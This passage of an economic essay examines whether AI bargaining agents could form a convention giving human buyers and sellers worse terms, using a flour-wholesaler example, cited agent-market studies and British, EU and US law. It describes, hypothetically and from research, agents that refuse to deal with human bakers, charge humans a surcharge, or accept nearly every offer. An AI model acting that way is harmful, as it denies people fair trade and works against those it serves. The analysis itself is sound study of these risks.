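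People who depend on such deals for a living could also lose much more than the average. Suppose a freelance translator would do a job for £70, and the client would pay up to £100. An even split gives the translator £85, and a 3–7 split gives £79, about 7% less. If all of the translator's work came through agents that followed the convention, the translator would lose about 7% of their income, 70 times the average in the calculation.

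### When agents refuse to deal with people

A refusal costs more than a bad price. If a wholesaler's agent will not sell to a human baker at all, the baker loses the whole 5 instead of 2, and the wholesaler loses its 5 too. With the starting values above, people would lose 0.25% of their spending, the other side would lose the same amount, and nobody would receive what either side lost.

The baker loses less if another mill will sell. At £98 a pallet, the baker gets £2 of the £10 gain from the trade instead of £5, a loss of £3. If nobody will sell, the loss is much larger than £5 a pallet, because £100 is only the value of one extra pallet to a bakery that already has flour, and a bakery with none has to close.

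The clearest refusals of 2026 were of AI agents, not people. In September, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent from its store, citing security and privacy, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Bars Meta’s Muse AI Agent From eCommerce Marketplace* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that retailers disagree about this and that some let outside agents in. Amazon's block was a company's policy, not a convention, and people could still shop there themselves. But it shows that a large seller can turn away a whole class of buyers in practice.

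### Why competition may not end a convention

Becker's model of prejudice gives a reason to expect unequal treatment to disappear. Suppose some wholesalers' agents turn away human bakers who offer £95, only because the agents are biased against people. Each refusal costs the wholesaler £5. A rival without the bias makes the sale, earns the £5 and can expand. In Becker's labour market, as Onuchic describes it, the least prejudiced employers end up hiring only Black workers and the most prejudiced only white workers. Arrow thought competition should eventually remove the prejudiced employers.

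The argument works well against refusals and against a preference for machine-written text, because both lose money for the agent's principal. It is weaker against a class convention. When a human baker expects to pay £97, an agent that asks for £95 earns £2 less on that sale, so a fair wholesaler makes less profit than one that follows the convention. In the simulations, such conventions could last for a very long time.

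But those simulations paired parties who could bargain only with each other. In a real market, a wholesaler can also undercut its rivals. It makes £7 on each pallet it sells to a human at £97 and £6 at £96, so the lower price pays if it brings in over a sixth more pallets. If bakers compare prices, a small cut could bring in far more than that, and rivals would have to follow. Charging everybody £95 is riskier, since the wholesaler would need 40% more sales to make up for the lower profit per pallet.

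Competition can therefore break the convention if buyers shop around. When searching takes effort, as in Dan Black's model of job search, even prejudiced employers can stay in business. AI agents should make it easy to compare offers, but early ones did little comparing. Bansal and colleagues simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by agents. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. They also strongly favoured the first offer they received, so answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. A wholesaler that cut its price to £96 would gain little from customers like these.

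The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. The result also concerns people who shop through an agent, and a baker who calls three mills may put more pressure on prices than an agent that accepts the first reply.

### Walking away and posted prices

A single seller with a public price can end a 7–3 convention by giving bakers a good enough alternative. If a cash-and-carry warehouse sells the same flour to anybody for £96 a pallet, no agent can get £97 from a baker who knows about it. The warehouse's price doesn't have to be low or fair to limit the baker's loss. At £96, the baker pays at most £1 a pallet more than the £95 that machines pay.

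Posted prices also remove the opportunity to discriminate if everyone sees the same price. An agent on a store's ordinary page pays what a person pays, so Forter's 80% figure is reassuring. But a website can show different prices to different visitors, so a store that recognises agents could give them a discount.

The spread of AI agents may reduce the number of posted prices. Companies used to buy many small items on standard terms because a human buyer's time cost more than haggling could save. An agent's time costs almost nothing, so Walmart can negotiate contracts that were once too small to bother with. If shops did the same with their customers, a convention could affect much more spending than it could today.

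An alternative helps only if the buyer takes it, and some AI agents don't. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), customers dealt with experts who knew more about the customers' needs than the customers did. Under some conditions, the customers' agents kept going back to the experts even though they would have earned more by staying away. Some experts' agents kept selling at a loss. Qian and colleagues found that language models accepted most offers in their trading game. In a market with good alternatives, a person who bargains alone and is willing to walk away might be better protected than one whose agent accepts nearly every offer.

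### Whether developers would notice and retrain

A single baker would struggle to detect the surcharge, because the price of flour varies for many other reasons. Suppose prices in otherwise similar deals have a standard deviation of £5. Someone would need records of about 100 deals with humans and 100 with AI agents to have an 80% chance of detecting a £2 gap. A large wholesaler could collect those records in a day, but a baker who orders once a month never would.

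In Project Deal, people with the weaker model got worse prices and did not notice. Anthropic found the price gap only because it had run the same market several times with different models.

The wholesaler has the records but profits from the surcharge. The agent's developer might want to remove the surcharge, especially after bad publicity, but may never see the prices or may not know which buyers were human. It would then have to rely on its own tests with invented sales histories.

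Retraining would be easy compared with changing a human custom, since one company can update thousands of agents at once. But it might not be enough, because a new model that reads the old sales records can learn the same pattern again. The agents' instructions also matter. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the patience that the researchers assigned to each side accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that their design produced. A wholesaler that told its agent to wait longer for humans than for machines could restore the old prices without changing the model.

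Developers replace their models often, so a convention that depends on one model's habits may not last a year. But a convention that depends on sales records and on what human bakers expect could outlast many models.

### What existing law covers

Anthropic writes that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf do not exist yet. General laws still bind the companies that use agents, but legislators wrote those laws to protect people from each other, not from getting worse terms than a machine would.

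Discrimination law protects listed characteristics. Britain's Equality Act 2010 lists nine, including age, disability, race and sex, but being human is not one of them. The Act may still help indirectly, because it restricts practices that apply equally to everyone but put a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. If older or disabled people were less likely to use an agent, a surcharge on humans could fall under this rule.

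Employment law has the same gap. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Giving a task to software instead of a person does not favour one of these groups over another. Title VII also generally excludes independent contractors, and therefore most freelancers.

Consumer law mainly requires honesty. In the EU, traders must tell consumers when they have personalised a price through automated decision-making. A shopper who reads the notice can look elsewhere, but the trader is still allowed to charge more. The rule does not cover a baker who buys flour for a business, because the baker is not a consumer.

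Competition law comes closer, but its rules against cartels require some agreement or coordination, and a convention can arise without either. European and British law also forbids a dominant company from putting trading partners at a competitive disadvantage by giving them different terms for equivalent deals, but a market of many medium-sized wholesalers has no dominant company. In the United States, the Robinson–Patman Act of 1936 can stop a seller from charging competing businesses different prices for the same goods if this may harm competition. The seller need not be dominant, and the buyer would not have to show that "human" is a protected class. A bakery that paid £2 more than a rival that used an AI agent might have a case, although the government has seldom enforced the Act in recent decades.

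Legislators could close the gap with a short rule requiring sellers to offer the same terms to humans and AI agents unless the cost of serving them differs. Inspectors could check compliance by placing the same order twice, once as a person and once through an agent.

### How the loss compares with other effects of AI

Having a weak agent may already cost people more than a class convention would. In Project Deal, the weaker model's disadvantage was about an eighth of the average price, roughly six times the 2% in the calculation. The second-hand goods traded there leave more room for haggling than flour does, so the disadvantage would probably be smaller in most markets.

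An agent can also cost its user money without any bargaining. When Bansal and colleagues gave shopping agents 100 search results instead of three, the customers' total gains fell by 44% with GPT-5 (which the researchers had set to reason very little), 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, and only 4% with GPT-4o. Slow bargaining also causes losses. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* estimates that delay used up 21% to 34% of the possible gains, although its figures depend on an assumed cost of waiting that the researchers treat as a stress test. Neither side gets the value lost to delay, whereas in the 7–3 convention the wholesaler gains the 20% of the surplus that the baker loses.

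Even a modest effect of AI on jobs would be larger than the loss from the convention. If AI put one worker in a hundred out of work for a year, workers would lose about 1% of all wages, ten times the percentage in the starting estimate. A worker on £30,000 who spent six weeks without a job would lose about £3,500 before any benefits. At £30 a year, a household would take more than a century to lose that much to the convention.

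The loss from the convention would be in the same range only if people commonly bought and sold by bargaining with AI agents, and did so in markets where the surplus is large. If people negotiated half of their spending this way and the surplus equalled the price, the same shift from 5 to 3 would cost them 10% of what they spend.
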